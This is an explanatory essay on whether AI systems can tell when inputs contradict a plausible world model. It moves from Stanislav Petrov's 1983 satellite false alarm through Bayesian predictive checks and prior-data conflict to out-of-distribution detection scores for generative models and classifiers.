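# Can AI systems recognize when their inputs contradict a plausible world model?

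## The judgment Stanislav Petrov made in 1983

A plausibility check tests whether information is consistent with a sensible account of the world. Information can be legible, complete and correctly formatted and still fail this check. For example, a payroll file that lists a school caretaker's salary as nine million a year can pass every format test, but a bookkeeper who knows roughly what caretakers earn will question that figure. Engineers, auditors and intelligence analysts routinely make such checks. Whether AI systems can do the same matters in practice because they now read and act on sensor data, documents and messages, often with no person looking at each input.

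The best-known human example is from 26 September 1983, when a Soviet satellite warning system showed American nuclear missiles flying towards the Soviet Union. Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet Air Defence Forces, was on duty. He correctly judged the warning false, partly because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles.

### The night at Serpukhov-15

Serpukhov-15, a closed military settlement south of Moscow, housed the control centre for Oko ("Eye"), a group of satellites that monitored American launch sites for the infrared light of missile engines. The Soviet Union already had ground radars, but these could not detect a warhead until it rose above the horizon. *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001) puts the warning time from radar at up to 15 minutes, and the satellites were meant to extend it to perhaps 30. *Soviet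 and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) dates Oko's formal acceptance into service to December 1982, nine months before the alarm. A computer processed the satellite data and classified any detections, but operators could also view the sensor images.

Shortly after midnight a siren went off and a red screen lit up with the word "launch". Petrov recalled in *Stanislav Petrov*, a 2013 BBC interview, that a minute later the siren sounded for a second missile, then for a third, a fourth and a fifth, and the alert changed from "launch" to "missile strike". The system rated the reliability of the warning as "highest". The crew checked the equipment and software, and Podvig writes that they found no malfunction. According to Chatham House's 2022 study *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making*, readings from other Oko satellites matched the first warning.

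Petrov had no sign of the missiles from any other source. The visual check did not confirm a launch, and a separate group of operators told him they had registered nothing. He told the BBC that those operators were only a support service and that the protocol required him to base his decision on the computer readouts. According to the Sun Journal, 80 technicians and 40 officers had jumped up and were looking towards his post. He telephoned army headquarters and reported a system malfunction. When nothing had exploded after 23 minutes, he knew the alarm was false.

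The likely cause of the false alarm was sunlight. Soviet designers had pointed the satellites at the edge of the Earth so that a rising missile would stand out against black space, as Forden explains in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. The shallow angle also helped because light reflected off clouds or snow had to pass through so much atmosphere that the air would absorb most of it before it reached the sensor. On that night, just after the autumn equinox, the satellite Cosmos 1382 was near the top of its orbit, almost 32,000 kilometres up, and the missile fields at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana lay on a straight line between it and the sun. Forden and colleagues suggest that high clouds over Malmstrom, above much of the absorbing air, then reflected sunlight towards the sensor like mirrors instead of scattering it in all directions as clouds normally do. The computer counted another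 launch each time a new cloud caught the light. Forden and colleagues call this explanation a guess, but it agrees with Podvig's account of the official inquiry, which blamed the software's handling of the signal in difficult lighting. It also fits the Soviet military's later decision to station a satellite over the Atlantic that saw the same missile fields from a different angle.

### His reasons, and what remains in dispute

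Petrov gave three main reasons for his doubt. First, he expected an American first strike to be overwhelming, as his superiors had repeatedly told him. "When people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles," Forden quotes him as saying. Second, the system was new and he knew its weaknesses. Chatham House notes that twelve Oko satellites had already failed and that he had spent weeks debugging the main computer. Third, ground radar showed nothing. In the BBC interview, he added that the alert looked too good. A target had to pass 28 or 29 checkpoints before the system rated it so highly, and he doubted that a real launch could have passed them all under that night's conditions.

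Petrov gave these reasons years later, and his accounts do not always agree. *Stanislav Petrov, the Russian Officer Who Averted a Nuclear War* (Shuster, 2017) quotes him as saying in 2015 that he did not want to be the one responsible for a third world war. In an Associated Press interview published in The Times of Israel as *32 years ago, this man saved the world*, he dismissed the same idea, which a film about him had used, saying that he had no time for such thoughts and had to decide how reliable the computer's information was. His reasons probably explain why doubt was justified better than they show what he was thinking in those minutes.

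Retellings also differ on when the missiles appeared. In some, Petrov dismisses a single missile and the other four appear later, but in his own interviews the count reaches five within about a minute. The difference matters because one missile looks more like an accident than a war. Podvig writes that, for this reason, Soviet leaders might not have retaliated even after a single nuclear detonation.

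Accounts differ on whether Petrov could have kept the warning from his superiors. The BBC presents him as a man who decided not to pass it on. Podvig finds that the computer forwarded the alarm automatically and that it appears to have reached the General Staff before Petrov's assessment did.

Sources disagree most about whether a launch would have followed. The BBC calls retaliation "almost certain" in the climate of 1983, three weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard. Podvig thinks a catastrophe was extremely unlikely, and his argument is stronger because it rests on how the command system worked. Soviet planning assumed that the country would absorb the first blows and then retaliate. On a credible warning, the leadership could issue a preliminary command that made it technically possible to transmit a launch order, but it would then have waited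 for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. "Nobody would've launched anything based on that information," Podvig told Korducki (2025) in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, told the Associated Press much the same, except that he said the leaders would have waited for radar confirmation. So Petrov probably did not save the world, but he quickly made a correct judgment that contradicted the readout he was supposed to trust.

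### What the judgment consisted of

It helps to take that judgment apart, since the pieces call for quite different kinds of knowledge.

Petrov had an idea of what an attack would look like. "The United States has begun a nuclear war" is a scenario, meaning one complete account of what is happening, specific enough to determine which observations are likely if it is true. In this scenario, hundreds of launches from many bases are likely. Petrov predicted this using a world model, which is whatever a person or system uses to predict what it should observe if a given scenario is true. A world model can be a set of physical equations or a trained neural network. Petrov's was an officer's education in nuclear strategy.

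Petrov's experience with the computer also gave him a rival explanation, a fault. Five missiles would be a strange attack, but he would have had to believe in it if nothing else could have put five launches on the screen. An accidental or unauthorised launch from a single base would also have explained five missiles rather well. The remark that nobody starts a war with five missiles rules out a war, but not a launch of this kind. Another possibility is spoofing, which means feeding a sensor a false signal that looks genuine. A competent spoofer who wanted to provoke the Soviet Union would have studied what Soviet officers expected to see, and would have shown them hundreds of missiles.

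Petrov also looked for independent evidence, meaning evidence from a source that the same fault or adversary could not corrupt together with the first. By that standard, much of the support for the warning was weak. The other Oko satellites shared a design and a style of orbit with the one that raised the alarm. The equipment check correctly showed that the machinery was working as its designers intended, but the problem was their assumption about what a bright spot at the edge of the Earth must be. The visual check, which was evidence against the warning, counts for less if bad weather prevented it, as Chatham House says, than if somebody looked and saw no missile, as Podvig says.

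The lack of radar detections was weaker evidence of a false alarm than most retellings suggest. According to Forden and colleagues' figures, radar would have detected an attack about 15 minutes later than the satellites. If Petrov's 23 minutes of waiting began with his telephone call, and a missile needed about half an hour to arrive, he called about seven minutes after the apparent launch, when radar would have shown nothing even during a real attack.

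Last, Petrov had to act before he could be sure. In several interviews he put the chances that the attack was real at 50-50, so what he should report depended on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Oko raised a false alarm in the ordinary sense, by reporting missiles that weren't there. For a plausibility check like Petrov's, which looks for bad warnings, a false alarm means doubting a true report, and a miss means accepting a false one. The leadership might have lost minutes of preparation if he had doubted a real attack. If he had accepted the sunlight as missiles, he would have put his authority behind a nuclear warning at one of the worst moments of the Cold War.

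Petrov's expectation that a first strike would be massive was the only part of his judgment that required knowledge of an adversary, specifically what American planners would want from a first strike and how they would carry it out. An engineer who knew nothing about strategy could have suspected the computer, asked the radar operators, and chosen what to report before time ran out.

### Weighing one scenario against another

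Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, shows how these considerations combine. It needs two ingredients. The prior probability of a scenario is how probable it was before the new observation arrived. The likelihood is the probability of the observation if the scenario is true. For two rival scenarios, the rule in odds form is:

$$\frac{P(\text{attack} \mid \text{report})}{P(\text{fault} \mid \text{report})} = \frac{P(\text{attack})}{P(\text{fault})} \times \frac{P(\text{report} \mid \text{attack})}{P(\text{report} \mid \text{fault})}$$

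The vertical bar means "given". In words, the odds after the report equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of the two likelihoods. As an example with invented numbers, suppose burnt toast is 100 times as common as a kitchen fire, and a smoke alarm sounds for 90 per cent of fires and 30 per cent of burnt toast. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the alarm raises the odds of fire against toast from 1:100 to 3:100. The alarm is evidence of fire, but burnt toast is still much more likely.

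Petrov's reasons affect different terms in this formula. A surprise attack was improbable, even in a tense autumn, which lowers the prior for attack. The satellites' poor record raises the prior for a fault. The small number of missiles lowers the likelihood of the report given an attack. The lack of radar detection after seven minutes barely changes the odds, because it was expected in both scenarios, but it would have become stronger evidence with every minute that passed.

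A broken computer might display almost anything, so the probability that it would display exactly five launches is also small. For the count to favor a fault, that probability only has to be larger than the probability that an attacker would send five. A low likelihood under one scenario is therefore no reason to reject it before comparing the likelihoods under the alternatives. Petrov also owed much to luck. Forden points out that the same glint might have registered as hundreds of launches, and thinks the Soviet Union might then have launched by mistake. Podvig's account of the command system makes a mistaken launch doubtful, but a count in the hundreds would certainly have been a reason to believe the warning.

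### Four ways for an input to be bad

A noisy input, such as a grainy satellite picture, is a true signal with disturbance mixed in. Filtering it or taking another reading often helps. An unfamiliar input is unlike the system's earlier inputs but may still be true, as the first image of a new type of missile would be. An impossible input, such as a warhead that crosses the Atlantic in two seconds or a count of minus four launches, breaks a law of physics or logic.

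The report on Petrov's screen had none of these defects. The United States had such missiles and could have launched five of them along that route. But the report didn't fit any sensible plan of attack, and nobody could have discovered this from the report alone, because it required comparing the report with what an attacker would be trying to achieve.

An input that is unfamiliar at the sensor can also look familiar by the time the system reports it. Forden notes that the glint may have come from the first such alignment since Oko entered service. The software converted it into a count of launches in the standard format, with the highest reliability rating, so the control room saw no sign that the input was unfamiliar.

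Chatham House raises the possibility that engineers could have written the missile count into the software as a rule, but objects that programmers cannot foresee every outcome and that a system trained in one environment may not work in another. A rule about five missiles would have caught the 1983 false alarm, which was caused by sunlight, but very few others. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) concludes that a human operator is also of little help unless they can reach Petrov's conclusion about the five missiles. The same condition applies to a machine. When a learned system receives a report that is clear, well formed and physically possible, can it recognise that no plausible scenario would produce what the report describes, and work out what probably produced the report instead?

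## Testing a scenario against the data

Statisticians address part of this question with a formal method called model criticism, which tests whether a model could have produced the observed data. A model here is a scenario specified in enough detail to give a probability to every possible observation. The main tool of model criticism is the predictive check, which compares the real data with data generated by the model.

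Bayes' rule alone cannot test a scenario against the data, because it only divides belief among the scenarios that somebody has listed, and the probabilities add up to one however badly every scenario fits. If Petrov had considered only a strike with hundreds of missiles and a strike with thousands, he would have ended up certain of a nuclear war, whatever the screen showed. The British statistician George Box therefore divided scientific learning into estimation and criticism in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980). Estimation means working out a model's unknown quantities on the assumption that the model is right, and criticism means testing that assumption.

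### How a predictive check works

The analyst picks a test quantity T, a single number computed from the data, such as the average, the maximum or the count of missiles. The analyst then generates many artificial datasets from the model, each the same size as the real one, and computes T for each. The p-value is the share of artificial datasets in which T is at least as extreme as in the real data. If 3 out of 1,000 artificial datasets have a maximum at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.003, which means that either something rare has happened or the model is wrong.

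Most models contain parameters, which are unknown numbers such as a failure rate, and the analyst needs values for them before generating anything. In Box's version, the prior predictive check, these values come from the prior distribution, which records what the analyst believed about the parameters before seeing the data. The resulting distribution of possible data is

$$p(y \mid A) = \int p(y \mid \theta, A)\, p(\theta \mid A)\, d\theta$$

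where $y$ is a possible dataset, $\theta$ the parameters and $A$ the model's assumptions. On a computer, this means drawing a value of $\theta$ from the prior, generating data with it, and repeating. Box's general-purpose check uses the probability of the data as the test quantity:

$$\Pr\{\,p(y \mid A) \le p(y_d \mid A)\,\}$$

Here $y_d$ is the observed data. The formula gives the probability that the model would produce data no more probable than $y_d$.

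*An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics* (Box, 1982) illustrates this with ten success-or-failure trials and a prior centred on a success rate of 20 per cent. Three successes give a p-value of 0.42, which is no cause for concern, while eight give 0.0013. In the second case, an analyst who skipped the check would still get an estimate from Bayes' rule. It would centre on 40 per cent, a compromise between the prior's 20 per cent and the observed 80 per cent, and nothing in its calculation would reveal the conflict.

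The problem is worse when the prior is very narrow. Someone almost certain that the rate is 20 per cent will still believe it after eight or even eighty successes. The predictive check still works because it measures how improbable the data were under that person's own beliefs.

An overall check does not show which assumption has failed, as Bailey and Box noted in *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism* (1980). They recommended separate checks, each sensitive to one possible fault. For example, an experimenter who suspects that laboratory temperature affects the measurements can choose a T that measures how closely the residuals follow the temperature. The residuals are the differences between the readings and the model's predictions.

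### The posterior check and the double use of data

Often nobody means the prior seriously. Analysts choose a very wide one for convenience and let the data do the work. Rubin (1984), in *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician*, gave a formal definition of a check that suits this practice, the posterior predictive check. The analyst first updates the parameters on the real data $y$ and then generates replicated data $y^{\text{rep}}$ from the updated model:

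$$p(y^{\text{rep}} \mid y) = \int p(y^{\text{rep}} \mid \theta)\, p(\theta \mid y)\, d\theta, \qquad p_b = \Pr\{\,T(y^{\text{rep}}) \ge T(y) \mid y\,\}$$

*Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies* (Gelman, Meng and Stern, 1996) extended the method and showed that the two checks can differ greatly. Its example used 100 imagined measurements with a known spread of 1 and an unknown centre. The prior allowed the centre to lie anywhere between minus and plus 100,000. The measurements averaged 5.1 and the largest was 8.1. In the posterior check, the simulated centres lay close to 5.1, and 149 of 1,000 simulated maxima exceeded 8.1. This gave a p-value of about 15 per cent, so the largest measurement was unremarkable. In the prior check, most of the simulated centres were in the tens of thousands, so a maximum of 8.1 looked far too small. The prior check would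 have rejected an adequate model because of a prior that nobody believed.

Critics object that the posterior check uses the data twice, once to fit the model and again to test it. In an extreme case, there is only one measurement, and the model's unknown centre could be anywhere. After updating, the centre lies around that measurement, so half of the replicated values fall above it and half below. If T is the measurement itself, the p-value is 0.5 whether the instrument read 5 or 5 million.

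In one of the comments published with the article by Gelman and colleagues, David Draper described a milder case in their own data. They had fitted insurance records with a model in which death rates never fall as people get older. Draper refitted it without the 63-year-olds. Under the refitted model, the most probable number of deaths at that age was 27 times as probable as the actual number. When he left the 63-year-olds in, the ratio fell to about 9, because the number he was testing had already influenced the fit.

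Rubin explained the general pattern in the same discussion. If a p-value is calibrated, a correct model produces values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so 5 per cent fall below 0.05. Posterior p-values tend to cluster around 0.5 instead, so a value of 0.05 is stronger evidence against the model than it appears. An analyst who applies the usual cut-off will therefore miss some bad models.

Gelman (2014) defended the check in *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks*, denying that it had a calibration problem. He said the p-value is the probability that replicated data would be more extreme than the real data, and that the check is meant to explore how a model misfits rather than to reject it at a fixed rate. Rubin saw little harm in keeping a correct model more often than the nominal rate implies. Draper preferred to set some data aside for testing, but Gelman and colleagues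 replied that this works best with plentiful data that have little structure. Nobody knows, for example, how to divide one brain scan into a part for fitting and a part for testing. Gelman and colleagues added that using the same data for both does less damage when T measures a feature that the fitting did not adjust.

These answers are reasonable for a statistician who is improving a model over several weeks, but much weaker for a warning system. If an officer took the five missiles as evidence that American planners liked small strikes, and then asked whether such planners would send five, he would find nothing odd. Anyone who checks a single report needs to set expectations before it arrives, as in Box's version.

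### Conflict between beliefs and data

*Checking for Prior-Data Conflict* (Evans and Moshonov, 2006) separates two possible causes of a failed prior check. The first is that the sampling model, which gives the probability of the data for each parameter value, may be wrong, in which case the data are surprising under every parameter value. The second is prior-data conflict, in which some parameter values would explain the data well but the prior gave them almost no weight.

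Evans and Moshonov recommended testing the sampling model first, since there is no sense in examining beliefs about the parameters of a broken model. If it passes, the analyst reduces the data to a minimal sufficient statistic, the shortest summary that keeps everything the data reveal about the parameters. They proved that the rest of the data cannot bear on the conflict. The check is

$$M_T\big(\,m_T(t) \le m_T(t_0)\,\big)$$

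where $m_T(t)$ is the probability that the model and prior together gave to the summary value $t$ in advance, $t_0$ is the observed value, and $M_T$ is the corresponding probability distribution. In their example, the prior again favours a success rate near 20 per cent, and the summary is the number of successes in ten trials. Nine successes give 0.000117, a clear conflict, while one success gives 0.74.

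Enough further data will outweigh a bad prior but will not correct a wrong sampling model, so it matters which one is at fault. Box doubted that anyone could separate the two cleanly, because an analyst can often move an assumption from the prior to the sampling model or back.

In these terms, Petrov saw a prior-data conflict within the attack scenario. Five missiles could produce five detections, but he thought an attack was very unlikely to be that small. Someone with no views on how nuclear wars begin would not have noticed a conflict. Likewise, in Evans and Moshonov's example, a prior that treats every success rate as equally probable gives a p-value of 1 for any number of successes, which indicates no conflict.

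### Why a low probability shows nothing by itself

A shuffled pack of 52 cards can lie in about 8 × 10<sup>67</sup> different orders, so whatever order turns up was extremely improbable, but that is no reason to suspect the dealer of cheating. Any observation is improbable if it is described in enough detail. A report that gives each missile's launch site and the exact second of its detection is extremely improbable under an attack, and equally so under a fault.

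Box's overall check avoids this mistake because it compares the probability of the data with the probabilities of other possible data. For the pack of cards, its p-value is 1, since every order is equally probable. But the p-value is also 1 when the cards come out in perfect sequence, from the ace of spades to the king of clubs. To detect that, the player needs a different test quantity, such as the number of neighbouring cards in sequence. People think of that quantity because they know that new packs come sorted and that dealers sometimes cheat.

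Draper made the same point against Gelman and colleagues, arguing that every choice of test quantity implies an alternative to some extent. Bruce Hill, another commentator, warned that without such guidance a statistician could search through an unlimited number of test quantities until one gave the desired p-value.

### Can anyone reject a scenario without a rival?

If the choice of T already suggests an alternative, perhaps the analyst should have to state that alternative. Statisticians have argued about this since the 1920s, and the 1996 discussion includes both positions.

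Gelman and colleagues thought that an analyst can reject a model without having a replacement. They wrote that a consumer can refuse a defective product even if it is the only one in the shop. Rubin agreed and gave the example of physicists, who had to be able to record the failings of Newton's theory before Einstein's existed.

Steven Lewis and Adrian Raftery replied by citing the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys, who remarked that a modern significance test, applied at any date in history, would have rejected every law of gravitation and left us with none. People have to make decisions with the best model they have. Robert Kass and Larry Wasserman agreed, and added Jeffreys's complaint that a p-value counts results more extreme than the one observed, so an analyst may reject a true hypothesis for failing to predict things that never happened. Hill was concerned that a small p-value is only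 a crude sign that a model is faulty, when the only serious alternative may be worse.

The two sides were closer than this suggests. Lewis and Raftery wanted analysts to use failed checks to find better models, and so did Gelman and colleagues, whose remaining argument was the practical one that an alternative is often too vague to have a likelihood. "Death rates sometimes fall with age" is an alternative to the insurance model, but it doesn't assign a probability to any particular number of deaths.

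They disagree about what to do after a check has failed and before anyone has found a better model. A scientist can keep using a model known to be faulty. In Hill's example, the launch of a space shuttle, the cautious choice is to wait. Petrov could not wait, because headquarters needed an assessment while the supposed missiles were in flight. In his situation, the advocates of rival models have the better argument. A failed check is enough reason to re-examine a report, but disbelieving the report means believing that something else produced it.

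### Petrov's case in numbers

A calculation with invented figures shows how much the rival matters. Suppose that a fault was 100 times as probable as a strike before Petrov considered the number of missiles. Suppose also that a strike would show five or fewer missiles with probability 0.01, because planners would almost always send more, and that a fault would do so with probability 0.9. The odds of strike to fault are then

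$$\frac{1}{100} \times \frac{0.01}{0.9} = \frac{1}{9{,}000}$$

The table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions and with the report. All the figures are illustrative.

| Report | Probability under a strike | Probability under a fault | Odds of strike to fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five or fewer missiles | 0.01 | 0.9 | 1 to 9,000 |
| Five or fewer, allowing for limited strikes | 0.05 | 0.9 | 1 to 1,800 |
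| Hundreds of missiles | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.9 to 1 |

In the first row, the small count lowers the odds of a strike by a factor of 90, nearly as much as all the earlier reasons for distrusting the alarm combined. That factor depends on how probable the count is under a strike and under a fault. If faults produced such small counts with a probability of only 0.0001, the same report would make the odds even. A predictive check on the strike scenario alone would give 0.01 in both cases, because the report's probability under a strike is the same.

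The second row allows for the possibility that American planners would have chosen a limited strike. Raising 0.01 to 0.05 makes a strike five times as probable relative to a fault, but a fault is still far more probable. Even if a strike were just as likely as a fault to show five missiles or fewer, the odds of a strike would only return to 1 to 100. With these figures, Petrov could have been badly wrong about American strategy and still have been right to blame the computer. His views on strategy would have mattered more in a worse crisis. If a strike and a fault had been equally probable beforehand, the odds of a strike after the count would have been 1 to 90, or 1 to 18 with the allowance for limited strikes.

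In the third row, the officer, the unreliable satellites and the prior odds are the same, but a strike is now almost as probable as a fault. General distrust of the equipment would not have been enough to dismiss a report of hundreds of missiles, but knowing how the equipment fails could have helped. If an engineer had known that a glint could also register as hundreds of launches, and had raised the probability that a fault would produce such a report from 0.01 to 0.1, the odds of a strike would have fallen to about 1 to 11.

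Petrov put the chance of an attack at 50-50, far above 1 in 9,000. With the likelihoods in the first row, he would have reached even odds only if he had started out thinking a strike was 90 times as probable as a fault, which doesn't fit his low opinion of the system. He probably had no precise likelihoods in mind, or did not trust them, so the formula could not have given him exact odds.

### The explanation nobody has listed

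The calculation also assumes that strike and fault are the only two possibilities. Box showed how badly such an assumption can mislead. In his example, an investigator considers three models and finds, after seeing the data, that their probabilities are 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998. If a fourth model that the investigator never considered is a thousand times as probable as the other three together, including it lowers the third model's probability from 0.998 to about 0.001.

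It is hard to assign a prior probability to "something I have not thought of", and harder to assign it a likelihood, because the scenario doesn't specify what one would observe if it were true. Suppose Petrov had seen hundreds of missiles and had beforehand considered an unknown cause as probable as a strike. He could have had no evidence for choosing the probability that such a cause would show hundreds of missiles. If he chose 0.5, the unknown cause would end up with 21 per cent of the total probability, and if he chose 0.01, it would end up with half of one per cent.

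Box's answer was to test the leading model even after it has beaten every listed rival. If it fits badly, the right explanation is probably missing from the list, and the pattern of the residuals may help identify it. This is the strongest argument for predictive checks without a stated rival, because comparing the listed models cannot show that the list is incomplete.

People also rely on broad categories they have experience with. Petrov could suspect a fault without thinking of sunlight reflecting off high clouds, and his experience with Oko gave him some idea of how often faults occurred. Such a category is only as good as the experience behind it, which may not have included a glint like that one. Gelman and colleagues conceded a similar limit in their reply to Hill about the space shuttle. If engineers have no data from launches at low temperatures, no statistical method can show them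 that their model fails there.

### Predictive checks on learned models

Box and his critics were mostly thinking of models whose assumptions a person had written down. A learned generative model is a neural network, fitted to examples, that can produce new examples of the same kind. It gets much of its content from this training. Researchers have begun to apply predictive checks to such models too.

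*Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling* (Dutta and Moran, 2026) is about models that describe each example with a few hidden numbers, called latent variables. One common type, the variational autoencoder, learns to compress examples into these numbers and to turn the numbers back into examples. To generate something new, users traditionally draw latent numbers from a bell curve. The results often look unrealistic because the latent numbers of real examples do not follow that curve. Many recent systems therefore add a second stage that estimates the distribution of real examples' latent numbers, called the aggregated posterior, and draws from it instead.

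Dutta and Moran's check tests the whole two-stage procedure. They train the model on one part of the data, estimate the latent distribution from a second, and hold out a third. They then generate many synthetic datasets, compute T for each, and compare the results with T for the held-out part. This avoids using the same data for both fitting and checking, and they derive conditions under which the p-values are calibrated for large samples.

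The check was tried on a classical model with ten measured variables and two latent ones, using 500 simulated datasets, each with 1,000 held-out points. The test statistic T was the overall average. When the true latent values formed two clusters but the model assumed a single bell curve, samples drawn from the bell curve did not match the held-out data. Samples from the aggregated posterior did, and their p-values were spread almost evenly, as they should be. In experiments with variational autoencoders, the second stage also improved the synthetic data when the real data had clusters or frequent extreme values.

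Passing a test of the overall average shows little, because a model can get the average right and still produce impossible individual examples. The developer must therefore choose a T that would expose the failures that matter.

A related problem arises in neural posterior estimation, where scientists train a network on simulated data to infer the simulator's settings, then apply it to real observations. *Goodness of Fit for Bayesian Generative Models with Applications in Population Genetics* (2025) notes that users of this method often assume that the simulator represents reality perfectly. If it doesn't, the network can still return an estimate, just as Bayes' rule did for Box's eight successes. The paper therefore considers it essential to ask whether the model could plausibly have generated the observed dataset. It also describes a remedy from 2022, Robust Neural Posterior Estimation,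 in which the analyst explicitly models the differences between simulation and reality.

Dutta and Moran's check needs a set of held-out observations, whereas Petrov had one report. A p-value for 1,000 held-out points shows whether a learned model resembles reality as a whole, but not which points, if any, the model could not have produced. To flag a single input, a developer has to score that input alone, and the obvious score is the probability that the trained network assigns to it.

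## Scores that flag unfamiliar inputs

Scoring an input by its probability under a trained network is one form of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which flags inputs that do not come from the distribution of a model's training data. An OOD detector gives each input a single score and flags the input if the score is below a threshold. Developers usually set the threshold so that a fixed share of familiar inputs, often 95 per cent, passes. They can rarely tune it on unfamiliar inputs because they do not know what those will look like.

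A generative model's likelihood can serve as a score for testing whether an input came from the same source as the training data. In 2018, serious problems with this approach emerged.

### Unfamiliar images with higher likelihoods

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested the idea in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) with Glow, a generative model that can compute an image's exact probability density. Density is probability per unit of volume, which is needed for continuous data because any single exact value has a probability of zero. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and then gave it pictures of house numbers from the SVHN set. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and house numbers 2.389, where a lower figure means a higher likelihood. Each picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so the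 gap adds up to about 3,300 bits. On this average, the house numbers had a density around 2<sup>3300</sup> times that of the photographs, although Glow had not been trained on any house numbers.

Nalisnick and colleagues got the same result when they trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, and when they used two other types of generative model. But a model trained on house numbers correctly gave house numbers the higher likelihood, so the effect did not occur in reverse.

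The asymmetry suggested that the cause was the simplicity of house-number pictures, whose pixel values vary less around a similar average. For a restricted version of Glow, such differences in mean and variance could account for the gap. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) addresses why these models never generate anything like a house number even though they give house numbers such high density. Probability is density multiplied by volume, and the simpler pictures occupy a region with almost no volume.

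### Typicality tests and likelihood ratios

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed to check whether an input resembles what the model would actually generate. In high dimensions this differs greatly from having a high density. Nearly all points drawn from a bell curve in 3,072 dimensions lie about 55 standard deviations from the centre (55 is roughly the square root of 3,072), because small deviations in thousands of directions add up. The centre has the highest density, but a draw practically never lands there. For a single input $x$, their test raises a flag if

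$$\left|-\log p(x) - H\right| > \epsilon$$

where $H$ is the average of $-\log p$ over the training data and $\epsilon$ is a tolerance that the developer sets with held-out familiar data. An input can therefore fail because its likelihood is too high, like that of the house numbers. The test caught several of the cases that likelihood alone had missed, but its success on the same pair of datasets varied drastically between types of model. It also has a blind spot for unfamiliar inputs whose likelihoods happen to fall in the normal range.

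In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) studied the problem in genetics, where a system that identifies bacteria from their DNA should not mistake a new kind for a known one. They trained a generative model on known bacteria, but its likelihood separated new bacteria from known ones poorly, with an AUROC of 0.626. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The likelihood depended heavily on a crude property, the share of the letters G and C in the sequence.

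Their repair was to train a second network, the background model, on copies of the data in which they had replaced random letters, typically 10 to 20 per cent of them. This destroys the meaningful patterns and leaves the general statistics. The new score compares the original model $p_\theta$ with the background model $p_{\theta_0}$:

$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) = \log \frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta_0}(x)}$$

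Whatever both models capture equally well cancels out. The ratio worked much better than likelihood alone on both images and genomes. It resembles the ratio in Bayes' rule, with scrambled data as the alternative hypothesis, but real unfamiliar inputs may not resemble scrambled data. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) shows how unstable such a score can be. With a model trained on CIFAR-10, one version of the ratio had an AUROC of 0.995 for pictures of house numbers at a fifth of their normal brightness, but only 0.312, worse than guessing, for the same pictures at 1.8 times normal brightness.

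### Density depends on how the data are written down

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) showed in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even a network that learned the exact density of the data could not reliably identify anomalous inputs from density alone, because density changes with how the data are represented.

Take squares whose sides are equally likely to have any length between 1 and 10 metres. If a database records the side, the smallest and largest squares have the same density. If it records the area, the smallest has ten times the density of the largest, because the large squares are spread over a wider range of areas. The general formula is

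$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = p_X(x)\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}$$

where $f$ is a reversible change of representation and the last factor corrects for how much $f$ stretches the space around $x$. Such a change neither adds nor removes information, so it should not affect whether a particular square is odd. Yet Le Lan and Dinh proved that one can rewrite almost any continuous dataset so that every point has the same density. A density threshold then cannot distinguish any point from any other, and a typicality test passes them all. They concluded that developers who rely on density are making hidden assumptions about which representation is the right one, and should state them.

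The proof concerns continuous data. For discrete data, changing the format doesn't change the probability, so a count of five missiles is equally likely whether the system stores it as a word or a digit. But the probabilities still depend on how finely the categories are divided. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, imagine a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If cats and dogs are equally common, a model that learns the frequency of each breed will rate a typical dog as 100 times as unusual as a typical cat, which doesn't help identify animals that are neither.

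### Scores taken from a classifier

A popular alternative takes the score from an ordinary classifier, a network that sorts inputs into known classes. For each class $k$ it computes a number called a logit, $f_k(x)$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used the largest of these probabilities as the score:

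$$s(x) = \max_k \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

A classifier's top probability is a bad measure of confidence if taken literally. One classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91 per cent. Real digits usually scored even higher, though, so the score still separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 0.90.

Softmax discards the overall size of the logits. Logits of 10 and 2 give exactly the same probabilities as logits of 3 and −5. The energy score, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keeps that information:

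$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$$

Familiar inputs tend to have lower energy. In one example from "Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection", a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 gave a top probability of 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 0.99 for an unfamiliar image of a house number, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

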